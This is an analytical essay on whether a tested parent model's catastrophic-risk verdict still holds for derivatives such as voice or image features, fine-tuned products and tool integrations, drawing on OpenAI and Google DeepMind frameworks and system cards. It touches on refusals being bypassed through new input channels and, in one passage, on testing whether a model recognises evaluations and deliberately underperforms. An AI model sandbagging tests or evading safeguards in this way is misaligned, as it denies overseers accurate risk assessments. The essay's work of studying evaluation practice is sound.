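# Whether a parent model's catastrophic-risk verdict holds for new modalities and fine-tuned features

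## What a catastrophic-risk verdict is, and what it means to reuse one

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause harm on a very large scale, for instance by making a biological weapon or attacking critical computer systems. A catastrophic-risk verdict is the judgement a developer publishes, when it releases a model, on whether the model reaches a level of capability that could enable severe harm and whether its safeguards suffice. Developers continue to change their models after the tests. They add speech or images, train a version for a special purpose, or connect the model to new tools. Each time, they must either test again or inherit the existing verdict, which means applying it to the changed product without repeating the tests behind it.

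OpenAI reused a catastrophic-risk verdict in March 2025, when it gave ChatGPT a built-in image generator that was part of the GPT-4o model. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI brings native image generation to ChatGPT* that OpenAI had introduced the capability alongside GPT-4o in May 2024 but only began rolling it out to users with this launch. In a footnote to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), OpenAI said the launch "did not trigger additional Preparedness evaluations beyond those originally conducted for GPT-4o". Preparedness evaluations are OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risk.

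On the next page of the same document, OpenAI warned that without safety controls the generator could "provide schematics and instructions for making weapons". This is compatible with the footnote, because a drawing of a homemade firearm is an instruction for making a weapon but falls far short of what OpenAI counts as catastrophic. Still, OpenAI reported no test of whether a good laboratory diagram helps a beginner more than a page of text does. The footnote therefore depends on an inference from the model tested in 2024 to the product launched in 2025.

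### How a developer reaches a verdict

The footnote linked to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first rules for severe-risk testing. Three weeks after the launch, OpenAI replaced it with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A third version may follow. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra, a model it had not yet released, came near the critical threshold for cyberattack.

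Under the 2025 rules, a verdict begins with a threat model, an account of who might use an AI system to cause severe harm and how. OpenAI counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI then derives thresholds from the threat model at two levels, High and Critical, which describe what a model could do or help someone do.

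In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to a novice, someone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a *known* biological or chemical threat. OpenAI judges this help relative to a novice with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and researchers call the difference uplift. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous *new* threat, comparable to the agents that the US Centers for Disease Control place in their most dangerous class. It is also Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards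 for a High model before release. For a Critical model it also requires them during development, and in biology it commits to halting development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Nobody can test directly whether a novice could make a weapon with a model's help, so the tests measure proxies. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and sets in advance a score that would indicate the model may have crossed a risk threshold. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory procedures. If the automated results are inconclusive, OpenAI can commission what it calls deep dives: probing by human experts, studies in a real laboratory, or assessments by outside evaluators.

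A test score means little unless the testers have tried hard to bring out what the model can do, an effort called elicitation. OpenAI aims to approximate everything a determined adversary could extract, so it tests a variant of the model that almost never refuses, on the strongest settings and with the best available scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan and use tools). It still regards the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to draw capability out of a finished model. A verdict can therefore go out of date even if the model doesn't change, and a product that launches a year later and inherits the verdict is relying on year-old tests.

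OpenAI's staff put the results in a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of senior people from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. It weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests are, rather than relying on a score alone. It then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass at each step from research to internal use to public release.

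Two of OpenAI's announcements show how much judgement goes into a verdict. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said it was treating gpt-5-thinking as High in biology, as it had treated ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that, based on test results and expert assessments of Astra, it could not rule out Critical capability in cyberattack. "High" on a system card may therefore mean that the developer found the capability, or only that it could not rule it out.

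Google, which builds the Gemini models through its laboratory Google DeepMind, also uses two kinds of level but divides them differently. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built mainly around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In the April 2026 version, Google added Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but less than severe. A model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to produce additional expected harm on a severe scale, relative to a world without generative AI. The tracked level covers the same actors but attacks of smaller consequence. Google's "critical" is thus closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical, despite the shared word. Google also defines its actor by limited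 resources, whereas OpenAI defines its novice by lack of skill.

### The capability verdict and the safeguard verdict

A published verdict usually contains two claims. The capability verdict covers what the model could do, or help someone do, without safeguards. The safeguard verdict covers whether refusals, filters and monitoring reduce the risk enough for release. A change to the model can invalidate either claim without affecting the other.

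OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has an example of each. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, the risks it found and the protections it built. OpenAI found that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches High in AI self-improvement. It defines that threshold as the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. In that category, OpenAI could release the models because their capabilities fall below the threshold. It treats all three as High in biology and cybersecurity, and released them only because it judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk in those categories.

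Google makes the same distinction, but calls the danger of a model without mitigations inherent risk and the danger that remains after mitigation residual risk. It considers a model that reaches none of the levels acceptable because the model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to the harm. It considers a model that reaches a misuse level acceptable for public release only after assessing the residual risk. At a Critical Capability Level, that assessment must include a safety case, a structured argument that the deployment is safe enough.

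Capability verdicts and safeguard verdicts need different evidence. Capability testers remove the model's refusals, which would otherwise hide what it can do, while safeguard testers leave the refusals on and try to get past them. A good result on the product as sold, with its refusals in place, therefore gives little support to a capability verdict, and a low score on a biology test gives no support to a safeguard verdict.

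The safeguard verdict is also the vaguer of the two. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but attaches no number to the phrase. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the document is not much of a commitment without a specified level of assurance. The objection applies particularly to inheritance, because outsiders cannot check whether a later product's safeguards are reliable enough if the developer has not stated how reliable the parent's had to be.

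In March 2025, OpenAI was reusing a verdict about capability. Three weeks after the footnote, it wrote that its evaluations had so far shown that even its most advanced models, including GPT-4o, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. OpenAI was therefore assuming that GPT-4o still lacked that capability after it gained the ability to generate images.

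For the launch, OpenAI mostly tested the safeguards. It had outside testers attack the image generator, turned thousands of their conversations into automated tests, and added synthetic ones. On 309 synthetic test cases about instructions for weapons, violence and other illicit activity, the system avoided a forbidden output 97.7 percent of the time with every protection switched on. The category is broad and includes theft, so the figure doesn't measure protection against biological weapons in particular. OpenAI also mentions an internal test of the generator's raw capabilities, which it used to choose topics for the outside testers, but it published no results. The catastrophic-risk verdict depended on the capability claim rather than on the safeguards, and the addendum contains no new evidence about that claim.

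### Parents, derivatives and four kinds of change

A parent model is a tested model that a developer uses as the basis or point of comparison for a later model, feature or product, called a derivative. When OpenAI releases a derivative, it often publishes an addendum to the parent's system card that reports what is new and refers to the card for the rest. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the safety mitigations for two successors to GPT-5 as "largely the same" as those in the GPT-5 card.

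A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, speech, still images or video. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a single neural network processes all of GPT-4o's inputs and outputs, whether text, sound or pictures. OpenAI described the image generator as embedded deep in GPT-4o's architecture, which makes it a rather odd derivative of that model. OpenAI may have made other changes before launching the generator, but the launch gave users an output that the network had been designed to produce from the start.

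Derivatives differ from their parents in four main ways.

New input modalities let people speak to a model or show it things. A user can photograph a failed experiment instead of describing it, which might make the model's help more useful. Users can also make a request through speech or images that the model would refuse in writing, and its refusal training may not have covered requests in that form.

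A new output modality changes how people receive the model's knowledge, but not the knowledge itself. A diagram may be easier to follow than a paragraph, and a voice may persuade where text does not. Text filters cannot inspect images, so the developer has to build other filters for them.

Further training alters the network. The developer may want only a warmer tone or better judgment about when to think at length, as with GPT-5.1, but the training can also raise a dangerous capability or weaken refusals. Nobody can tell from a description of the training's purpose whether it has done either.

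New tools extend what a model can act on, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or someone's email, without changing the network. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the system card of GPT-6 Astra, which it had already released as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. The appendix covers "dots", always-on agents that OpenAI describes as built on existing model and agent capabilities.

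Many products combine these changes. ChatGPT Images 2.0, a later successor to the 2025 image generator, has a "thinking mode" that uses reasoning and live web search to make pictures. OpenAI assessed this product separately instead of relying on an older model's verdict. In its *System Card* (2026), OpenAI dealt with cyberattack and AI self-improvement by arguing that an image model cannot write and run code in a way that would scale attacks or speed up research. For biology, staff tested the model with prompts meant to produce images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances like biotoxins. A bioweapons expert examined the results and, in limited cases, judged the images accurate enough to potentially give a novice uplift. OpenAI then set its safeguards as if the model were High in biology and wrote a version of its biological safety policy specifically for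 images.

This result is evidence against assuming that image generators inherently fall below the threshold, and OpenAI obtained it only because it tested the new output directly. It does not prove the 2025 footnote wrong, because Images 2.0 is a newer system that, by OpenAI's account, has much greater world knowledge and handles dense text better. OpenAI also did not report the number of prompts or a comparison with written answers to the same requests, so the danger may have come from the model's knowledge, regardless of the output format.

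Developers and lawmakers have rules on when a change to a model requires a new assessment, but those rules don't determine whether the old verdict is still true. That depends on what changed and which part of the verdict is being reused. A model trained to handle speech may have no more knowledge of pathogens than before, yet give answers aloud that it would have refused to give in text. The earlier verdict on its capabilities would then still hold, but the verdict on its safeguards would not. A model fine-tuned on scientific work may refuse requests as reliably as its parent but cross a capability threshold that the parent did not reach.

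## The argument for reusing a parent model's verdict

In its footnote on the image generator, OpenAI gave a conclusion and left out the argument. The argument has four premises, and a developer needs the same four whether the derivative is a voice model, a translation service or a fine-tuned product:

1. The parent's verdict is sound and current.
2. The derivative has no more threshold-relevant capability than the parent.
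3. The new channel opens no new route to harm.
4. Where the verdict depends on safeguards, they work as well through the new channel as through the old one.

If all four are true, the parent's verdict holds for the derivative. A capability is threshold-relevant if it counts towards one of the developer's danger levels, as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure does and writing verse does not. The channel is how requests reach the model and how its answers reach people or other software, such as typed text, speech, images or a connection to a tool.

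The parent's verdict is sound if the testers elicited most of the parent's capabilities, and current if no later findings have superseded their results. A developer that underestimated the parent repeats the error in every product to which it applies the verdict.

Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. Two models might give the same instructions for a laboratory step, one on a screen and the other aloud to someone whose gloved hands are busy and who can ask what to do when the sample turns cloudy. The models may not be equally helpful, even though they have the same knowledge. OpenAI and Google define their weapons thresholds by how much a model helps people, so equal knowledge alone does not justify giving both models the same verdict.

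### Which premises each verdict needs

A developer that reuses a parent model's finding of "below the threshold" needs the first three premises but not the fourth, because that finding does not depend on safeguards. OpenAI was in this position in March 2025.

A safeguard verdict needs all four because the developer judged the safeguards sufficient for a particular degree of danger. A filter that misses one harmful request in a thousand may be good enough for a model that gives a novice modest help, but far from good enough for one that could design a new pathogen. If the derivative is more capable than its parent, the same filter leaves more risk.

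Developers can also reuse a finding that the parent *has* reached a threshold. Suppose OpenAI treats the voice version of a High model as High without testing it. If the voice version is weaker, the company has only built safeguards it did not need. The serious mistake would be to miss a derivative that has reached Critical, so the premises about capability and channel still apply, but to the Critical threshold. The premise about safeguards then matters most, because the release depends on them.

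Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reuses the capability verdict from the previous version, Gemini 3.7 Flash. It also reports that the new model did 5.4 percentage points worse on an automated test of safety across languages. The test measures compliance with Google's general content policies, and staff who reviewed the flagged answers judged the losses overwhelmingly to be false alarms or not egregious. The decline therefore does not affect the capability verdict. A developer reusing a safeguard verdict, however, would have had to check whether protection against weapons requests had also weakened in those languages.

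### "Less capable" and "no meaningful change"

Google DeepMind's model cards, the short documents it publishes with each model, contain two forms of the argument for reusing a parent model's verdict. The two forms differ in what they claim about the derivative's capability.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, published on 26 March 2026, applies the verdict on an already tested model to a derivative that holds spoken conversations in real time and accepts audio, images, video and text. Google DeepMind relied on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, in which the model reasons for longer before it answers. It called this its most generally capable model at the time and had found that it reached no Critical Capability Level. Its assessments showed Flash Live to be less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it was confident that Flash Live was unlikely to reach any such level either. The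 argument predates Flash Live and is not specific to audio. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, from December 2025, relied on results for Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 3 Flash was the less capable of the two.

The other form appears in Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (26 August 2026), which covers one model that translates speech as people talk and two that transcribe it. Google DeepMind compared them with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash and found no "meaningful new" capabilities relevant to its Critical Capability Levels (its danger levels) and no "material increases in performance". It concluded that none of the three was likely to reach one of those levels.

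Let *T* be the threshold on some test of dangerous capability, *P* the tested model's score and *D* the derivative's. The "less capable" argument rests on the premises that *D* < *P* and *P* < *T*, which imply that *D* < *T* however close *P* is to *T*. The "no meaningful change" argument rests only on the premise that *D* is at most *P* + δ, where δ is the largest increase the developer would dismiss as immaterial. To conclude that *D* < *T*, the developer must also know that *P* is more than δ below *T*. Google DeepMind attaches no figure to "material" in the August card, so a reader cannot tell how far below *T* the tested model must score.

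In its *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card*, published in June 2026, Google DeepMind called Live Translate less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August it made the weaker claim about the same product and did not explain the change. The most likely reason is that the August wording had to cover three models and closely follows the rule in Google's April framework on when a new version needs a new assessment. The new wording is not a sign that the translator had become more dangerous.

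In the August card, Google DeepMind compared the audio models for capabilities relevant to both its Tracked and its Critical levels, but drew a conclusion only about the Critical ones. The omission may be a drafting error, since a week later the company used the same argument for Gemini 3.8 Flash and covered both. It also wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached no Tracked level, and referred readers to that model's card. But the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) dates from February, two months before Google introduced Tracked levels, and contains results only for the Critical ones. The card therefore does not support the claim, though the company may have tested Gemini 3.1 Pro against the Tracked levels since then.

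### The tested model need not be the parent

Google DeepMind built Flash Live and the Gemini 3.5 Audio models on Gemini 3 Pro, which it assessed in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*. However, it compared the audio products with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also descends from Gemini 3 Pro, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which descends from Gemini 3.6 Flash.

In principle, a developer can show that a product is below a ceiling by using any tested model as the ceiling, related or not, as long as that model is more capable in every respect that matters. A newer and stronger model is the natural choice, but the developer then loses some of the support that comes from comparing closely related models. If Flash Live has the same underlying knowledge as Gemini 3 Pro, that is a reason to expect the two to score alike, but it doesn't show how either compares with Gemini 3.1 Pro. That requires a direct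 comparison, which Google DeepMind has not published for any of these audio products.

For Flash Live, Google DeepMind published results on three benchmarks, which test following instructions through a long spoken conversation, reasoning about audio, and booking travel through a series of function calls (requests that operate other software). It gave no scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro on any of them. Flash Live's score on the audio reasoning test also depended heavily on how much it reasoned before answering, ranging from 70.5 percent at the lowest setting to 95.9 percent at the highest, and Google DeepMind does not state which setting it used when it judged the model less capable. For Live Translate in June, the only tests Google DeepMind described measured translation quality, delay, and how natural the voice sounded, none of which bears on weapons or cyberattack.

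The company refers to "our assessments", and there is no reason to doubt that it made some. Outsiders can follow the argument, but they cannot check its premise about capability without knowing which tests the company ran, what each model scored, whether the testers spoke or typed their requests, and whether they had removed the model's refusals.

### The case for inheriting

Developers nonetheless have good reasons to reuse a parent model's verdict. The best is that a language model learns most of what it knows during its first and longest stage of training, on a vast body of text and other data. Training it afterwards to speak, or to translate without pausing, does not teach it any new virology. Google DeepMind refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the architecture and training data of its audio models. The phrase "based on" could mean that a product uses the same weights (the numbers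 a network learns in training) or that it is a smaller network derived from them. A smaller network would usually know less, which supports reusing the verdict.

Live Translate is one of the most favourable cases for reusing a parent model's verdict. According to Google's developer page *Gemini 3.5 Live translate*, the product translates speech and cannot call functions, run code, search the web or reason before it answers. Someone who wants to attack a power grid gains very little from it, and an expert who spent a week testing it for cyberattack would probably learn nothing. The underlying network might be able to do more, but customers only have access to the restricted service.

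Full testing also takes a lot of work, and developers release many models. Google DeepMind's index of releases, *Model cards*, lists ten Gemini cards published or updated between 21 July and 5 November 2026, roughly one every eleven days. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new frontier model, the blogger thezvi counted 14 pages in the model card and 217 in the safety report (*Gemini 4 Argon*). For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons alone, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers threat modelling, assessments against both kinds of level, and testing by independent outsiders. The same chapter examines whether the model recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them. The report also covers cyberattack and manipulation, and a separate chapter assesses the safeguards against misuse. If a developer did all this for every translator, its specialists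 would have less time for models like Argon. By thezvi's account, Google could not rule out that Argon had reached some of its thresholds. This is a sound reason to concentrate testing where the danger is greatest, but it is not evidence that an untested product is below a threshold.

The remaining reason to reuse a parent's verdict is that the parent may have tested well below the dangerous level. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level as an early warning. If a frontier model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. It calls the gap between the two levels a "safety buffer". If the buffer is wide enough, a developer does not need to compare parent and derivative precisely, because no plausible difference between them would bring the derivative to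 the critical level.

In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the alert threshold in four of the five areas that Google DeepMind tested: weapons, manipulation, machine-learning research, and misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). In weapons, the model could give highly accurate and actionable information, but its instructions for critical stages were not novel, complete or detailed enough to significantly help an attacker of limited means. The same margin below the threshold could cover Flash Live, which came out about five weeks later. In the fifth area, cyberattack, Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold and Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable still. Google DeepMind tested further and concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro remained below the critical level.

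By August the buffer had shrunk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached the alert thresholds for both cyberattack and weapons, but no Tracked or Critical level. In the weapons tests, some experts got accurate and actionable information from the model for every stage of both scenarios. Google DeepMind still placed it below the critical level because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

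The buffer therefore cannot justify inheriting Gemini 3.7 Flash's verdict in those two areas, so the argument depends entirely on the comparison between the models. This is a minor concern for a transcription service but a much larger one for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google DeepMind presents as an advance in software engineering and agentic tasks. The company also found no material increase in the areas its safety framework covers, including cyberattack. Both statements can be true, but a model that gets better at writing software may well get better at breaking it, and the card does not include the threat test scores that would settle the question.

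### Why a lower average is not enough

Suppose a developer tests for cyberattack risk by having a model use tools to break into a simulated network, and sets the alert level at 60 points. The parent model scores 48. The developer then trains a voice assistant from the parent, including a lot of practice at operating other software, and compares the two models on general benchmarks. The assistant averages 3 points lower, so the developer judges it less capable and reuses the parent's verdict without running the cyberattack test. The assistant would have scored 63 on that test, 15 points more than its parent and above the alert level. All the figures here are invented.

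| | Parent | Derivative | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on general benchmarks | 70 | 67 | −3 |
| Tool-based threat test (alert level 60) | 48 | 63 | +15 |

The assistant scores 3 points above the alert level. An alert only calls for closer examination and does not make the assistant a catastrophic risk. However, the developer will not examine it further because it believes the score is at most 48.

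The developer could not have relied on the general average for a warning, because losses on some tests can hide a gain on another. Suppose the average covers five equally weighted tests, one of which resembles the threat test. If the assistant gains 15 points on that test and loses 7.5 on each of the other four, the average falls by 3. Training for a special purpose can easily produce this pattern, since it improves one skill and may let others decline.

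The parent's verdict holds for the derivative if the derivative's gain on the threat test itself is smaller than the parent's distance from the alert level. Here the gain is 15 and the distance is 12, so the verdict does not hold. Had the parent scored 40, the assistant would have scored 55 and the inherited verdict would have been correct. The condition has to be met separately for every danger the developer tracks, because a wide margin in biology does not make the verdict reliable for cyberattack.

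The example may be somewhat contrived, since models that do worse on most tests tend to do worse on nearly all of them. In the results that Google DeepMind published, Gemini 3.7 Flash beat its parent, Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 18 of 20 measures, but the gains were very uneven. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number, the new model rose from 52 to 56. It gained 14.1 percentage points on a test of operating a computer and 16.7 on a test of long software-engineering tasks. The units differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a small change in a composite score can evidently accompany a large change in tool use.

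The order of two models can also reverse between the composite index and a single test. In the same table, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scores 55 on the composite index and Gemini 3.7 Flash scores 56, but Claude leads by 33.3 percent to 26.3 on Agent's Last Exam, a test of tasks on a desktop computer. The models come from different companies, so this is weaker evidence about a parent and its derivative than a reversal within one family would be. Within Google's family, Flash Live scored 90.8 percent on the travel-booking test, a large improvement in tool use over the previous voice model's 71.5. This is a hint that a model with a lower average might overtake a tested one on tool use, though booking flights is harmless and the comparison is with an older voice model rather than with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

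Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro show that general capability can be a poor guide to a specific dangerous capability. The company considers the model most generally capable in Deep Think mode, but found that this mode did considerably worse at cyberattack than the ordinary mode after accounting for the cost of the extra computation. Deep Think showed no higher cyberattack capability even when it used a lot of computation. The company tested both modes, so this did not affect its verdict on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer that had tested only the most generally capable version would have misjudged the model's maximum cyberattack capability, and would have repeated the error for every product judged against that result.

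## What company frameworks and laws count as a change that needs a new assessment

Developers can't repeat weeks of expert testing after every update, so they need a rule for deciding which changes are large enough to require a new assessment. OpenAI and Google have each published one, and the European Union and California now have laws that give such rules some legal force. The rules mostly depend on whether capability has risen. They differ on what to compare the new model with, and on whether a new feature can count when the model is no more capable than before. Some require only a document, not a test.

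### OpenAI's 2023 rule

In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to run its threat tests as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. In particular, it promised tests whenever there was a major algorithmic breakthrough or effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods) more than doubled. A rise in any one category of risk was enough to trigger the company's procedures, because capabilities in different fields do not improve at the same rate. A new modality mattered only if it changed what the model could do.

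OpenAI also promised to test versions of the model besides the one it meant to sell. Its staff would fine-tune these versions for a particular kind of misuse, without mitigations, to approximate the "worst known case". Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A tester might use it to make a model as good as possible at finding software flaws.

That promise matters a good deal for whether a product inherits its parent's verdict. Let *W* be the score of the best such version on a threat test. A product that the company later fine-tunes from the same parent for customer service or web browsing should score no higher than *W*, because the testers, unlike the product team, were trying to raise that score. If *W* is below the danger threshold *T*, the verdict covers the product before anyone has built it. Product training can raise the derivative's score *D* above the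 parent's own score *P*, so a *P* below *T* is not enough. This reasoning assumes that the testers trained their version well and that the product team does not use far more data or computation than they did.

### What changed in April 2025

Version 2 of the framework has a broader rule. OpenAI applies it to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. A Safeguards Report records the ways in which a deployment could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, and the risk that remains. OpenAI gives four examples of what the rule covers:

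- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company;
- any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, even if only employees use it;
- any significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune it or adding "significant new features", if the change makes the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable;
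- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. The example about deployment improves on the beta version because a new feature can now trigger a new assessment even if the model's weights haven't changed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an otherwise critical review, endorses the wide scope.

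A footnote narrows this further. If OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or quantizes a model from a parent that did not cross a High threshold, the new model will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly. (Quantizing a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it is cheaper to run.) OpenAI therefore presumes that the parent's verdict carries over to the new model. The footnote refers to safety measures, not tests, but OpenAI attached it to the list of what the framework covers.

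The presumption has become less useful to OpenAI as its models have improved. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and cybersecurity, so it cannot rely on the footnote in those categories for a product fine-tuned from one of them. It could perhaps still rely on the footnote in AI self-improvement, where the parent models remain below High, but the wording leaves unclear whether the footnote applies to each category separately.

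### Adler's objection

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. He wrote that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments", but also said he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

"Tests of fine-tuned models" could mean tests of products that OpenAI has fine-tuned, or tests in which staff fine-tune a model to see how dangerous it can become. Adler's earlier post, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, suggests that he meant the second kind. In it, he urged companies to deliberately train versions of a model for a dangerous task, such as designing a new bioweapon, and to test those versions. He praised OpenAI as the only company to have committed to such tests,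 but he could not tell from its public reports whether it was running them.

The text of version 2 supports Adler's account. OpenAI still tests a variant that almost never refuses, but it now mentions fine-tuning only for cases where outsiders' expected access calls for it, such as before a release of the weights. The change log lists twelve key changes, and the item on elicitation promises more detail about the company's methods without mentioning that OpenAI has dropped its general commitment to test fine-tuned versions. Independently of Adler, thezvi warned readers in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* not to rely on the change log because it is incomplete.

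Goldman and Kahn quote no reply from OpenAI, but version 2 provides grounds for one. OpenAI tests for what an adversary could extract, and someone who can use a model only through ChatGPT cannot retrain it. A score obtained by retraining therefore overstates the help that person would get. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, and OpenAI kept retraining as a test for such models. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether malicious fine-tuning could bring its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

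This is a fair defence where outside attackers are concerned, but not for OpenAI's own next product, because OpenAI can retrain its models and does so whenever it makes a fine-tuned feature. Tests limited to what a customer could do with the parent give little information about what OpenAI might unintentionally produce by retraining it. OpenAI dropped the evidence that would have justified extending a parent's verdict to its fine-tuned descendants, and in the same revision added a presumption that the verdict covers them.

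Losing the fine-tuning commitment may have made little practical difference. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* claims that OpenAI had ignored the commitment while it was in force. But outsiders lost a written standard they could have held the company to.

### Whether version 2 is still in force

OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, says the company "will evolve" the framework but gives no date. The changes it describes concern how OpenAI monitors, aligns and contains models during training. None of them addresses when a voice feature or a fine-tuned product needs a new assessment.

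Version 2 appears to have remained in force through the autumn. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, which linked to the company's announcement of the April 2025 text. In that text, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was still using the old labels on 5 November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

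The safety reviews that OpenAI described two weeks later apply to a new model each time it moves closer to public release. They do not clearly cover a feature that the company adds to a model already on sale, so the April 2025 rule still matters for derivatives.

### Google's two conditions

Google sets out a more explicit procedure in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026:

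1. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google carries out a full "critical capability assessment". It may skip this for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers.
2. For later versions, staff assess whether capability has changed materially. They do this at the end of a post-training run, the stage in which a developer refines a model after its initial training. They draw on the model's provenance, size, modality and scores on general benchmarks.
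3. They may also run light-weight versions of the threat tests, including automated ones, to confirm that the model remains below the danger levels.
4. Google requires another full assessment only if the model has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" *and* Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks.

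The best feature of Google's procedure is that it compares each new version with the last one that went through a full assessment. In an invented example, a model scores 48 on a threat test with an alert level of 60, and three updates each add 4 points. Each gain looks small compared with the previous release, but the third update scores 12 points above the last fully tested model and reaches the alert level. OpenAI names the existing reports as the baseline for changes in deployment but does not specify a baseline for incremental updates.

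Requiring both conditions makes sense when the parent is far below the danger level, since even a large gain may then be harmless, but it can fail when the parent is close. If the parent had scored 58, a gain of 3 points would have taken the derivative past the alert level. If Google regarded 3 points as immaterial, it would not have to do a full assessment, even though the reason for accepting the risk might no longer hold. The light-weight tests in step 3 could catch this, but Google only says that it "may" run them. Google could avoid the problem by judging what is material by the distance to the nearest danger level. The wording allows this but does not require it.

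This distance can change because Google can move its alert thresholds. Google sets them based on how fast it expects models to improve, since they have to provide warning before the next full assessment. If progress is faster than expected, Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds. It may also update a threshold that a model has reached if it judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant. "Below the alert threshold" may therefore refer to different levels of capability on two successive model cards.

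Modality is one of the inputs in step 2, but Google does not explain how much it counts. Speech or image output can trigger a full assessment only if Google regards it as a meaningful new capability. General benchmarks are a weak guide to this because the average score can fall while one dangerous skill improves.

Both conditions also concern only capability. A voice model with the same capabilities as its parent meets neither, even if it answers aloud requests that the parent refused in writing. Google covers safeguards in a separate assessment of residual risk. On a natural reading, a voice version of a model at a Tracked or Critical level needs its own residual-risk assessment even if it is no more capable than its parent. For a model below every level, Google's verdict does not depend on refusals, so the procedure has no gap there.

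### Europe and California

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it meets the requirements of the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act and of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own practice.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to keeping a Safety and Security Model Report for models subject to the EU law. If the company has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined", it will complete a new risk assessment and then update the report. The framework gives three examples: further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities; use of the model, or integration into OpenAI's systems, that materially increases risk; and a serious incident.

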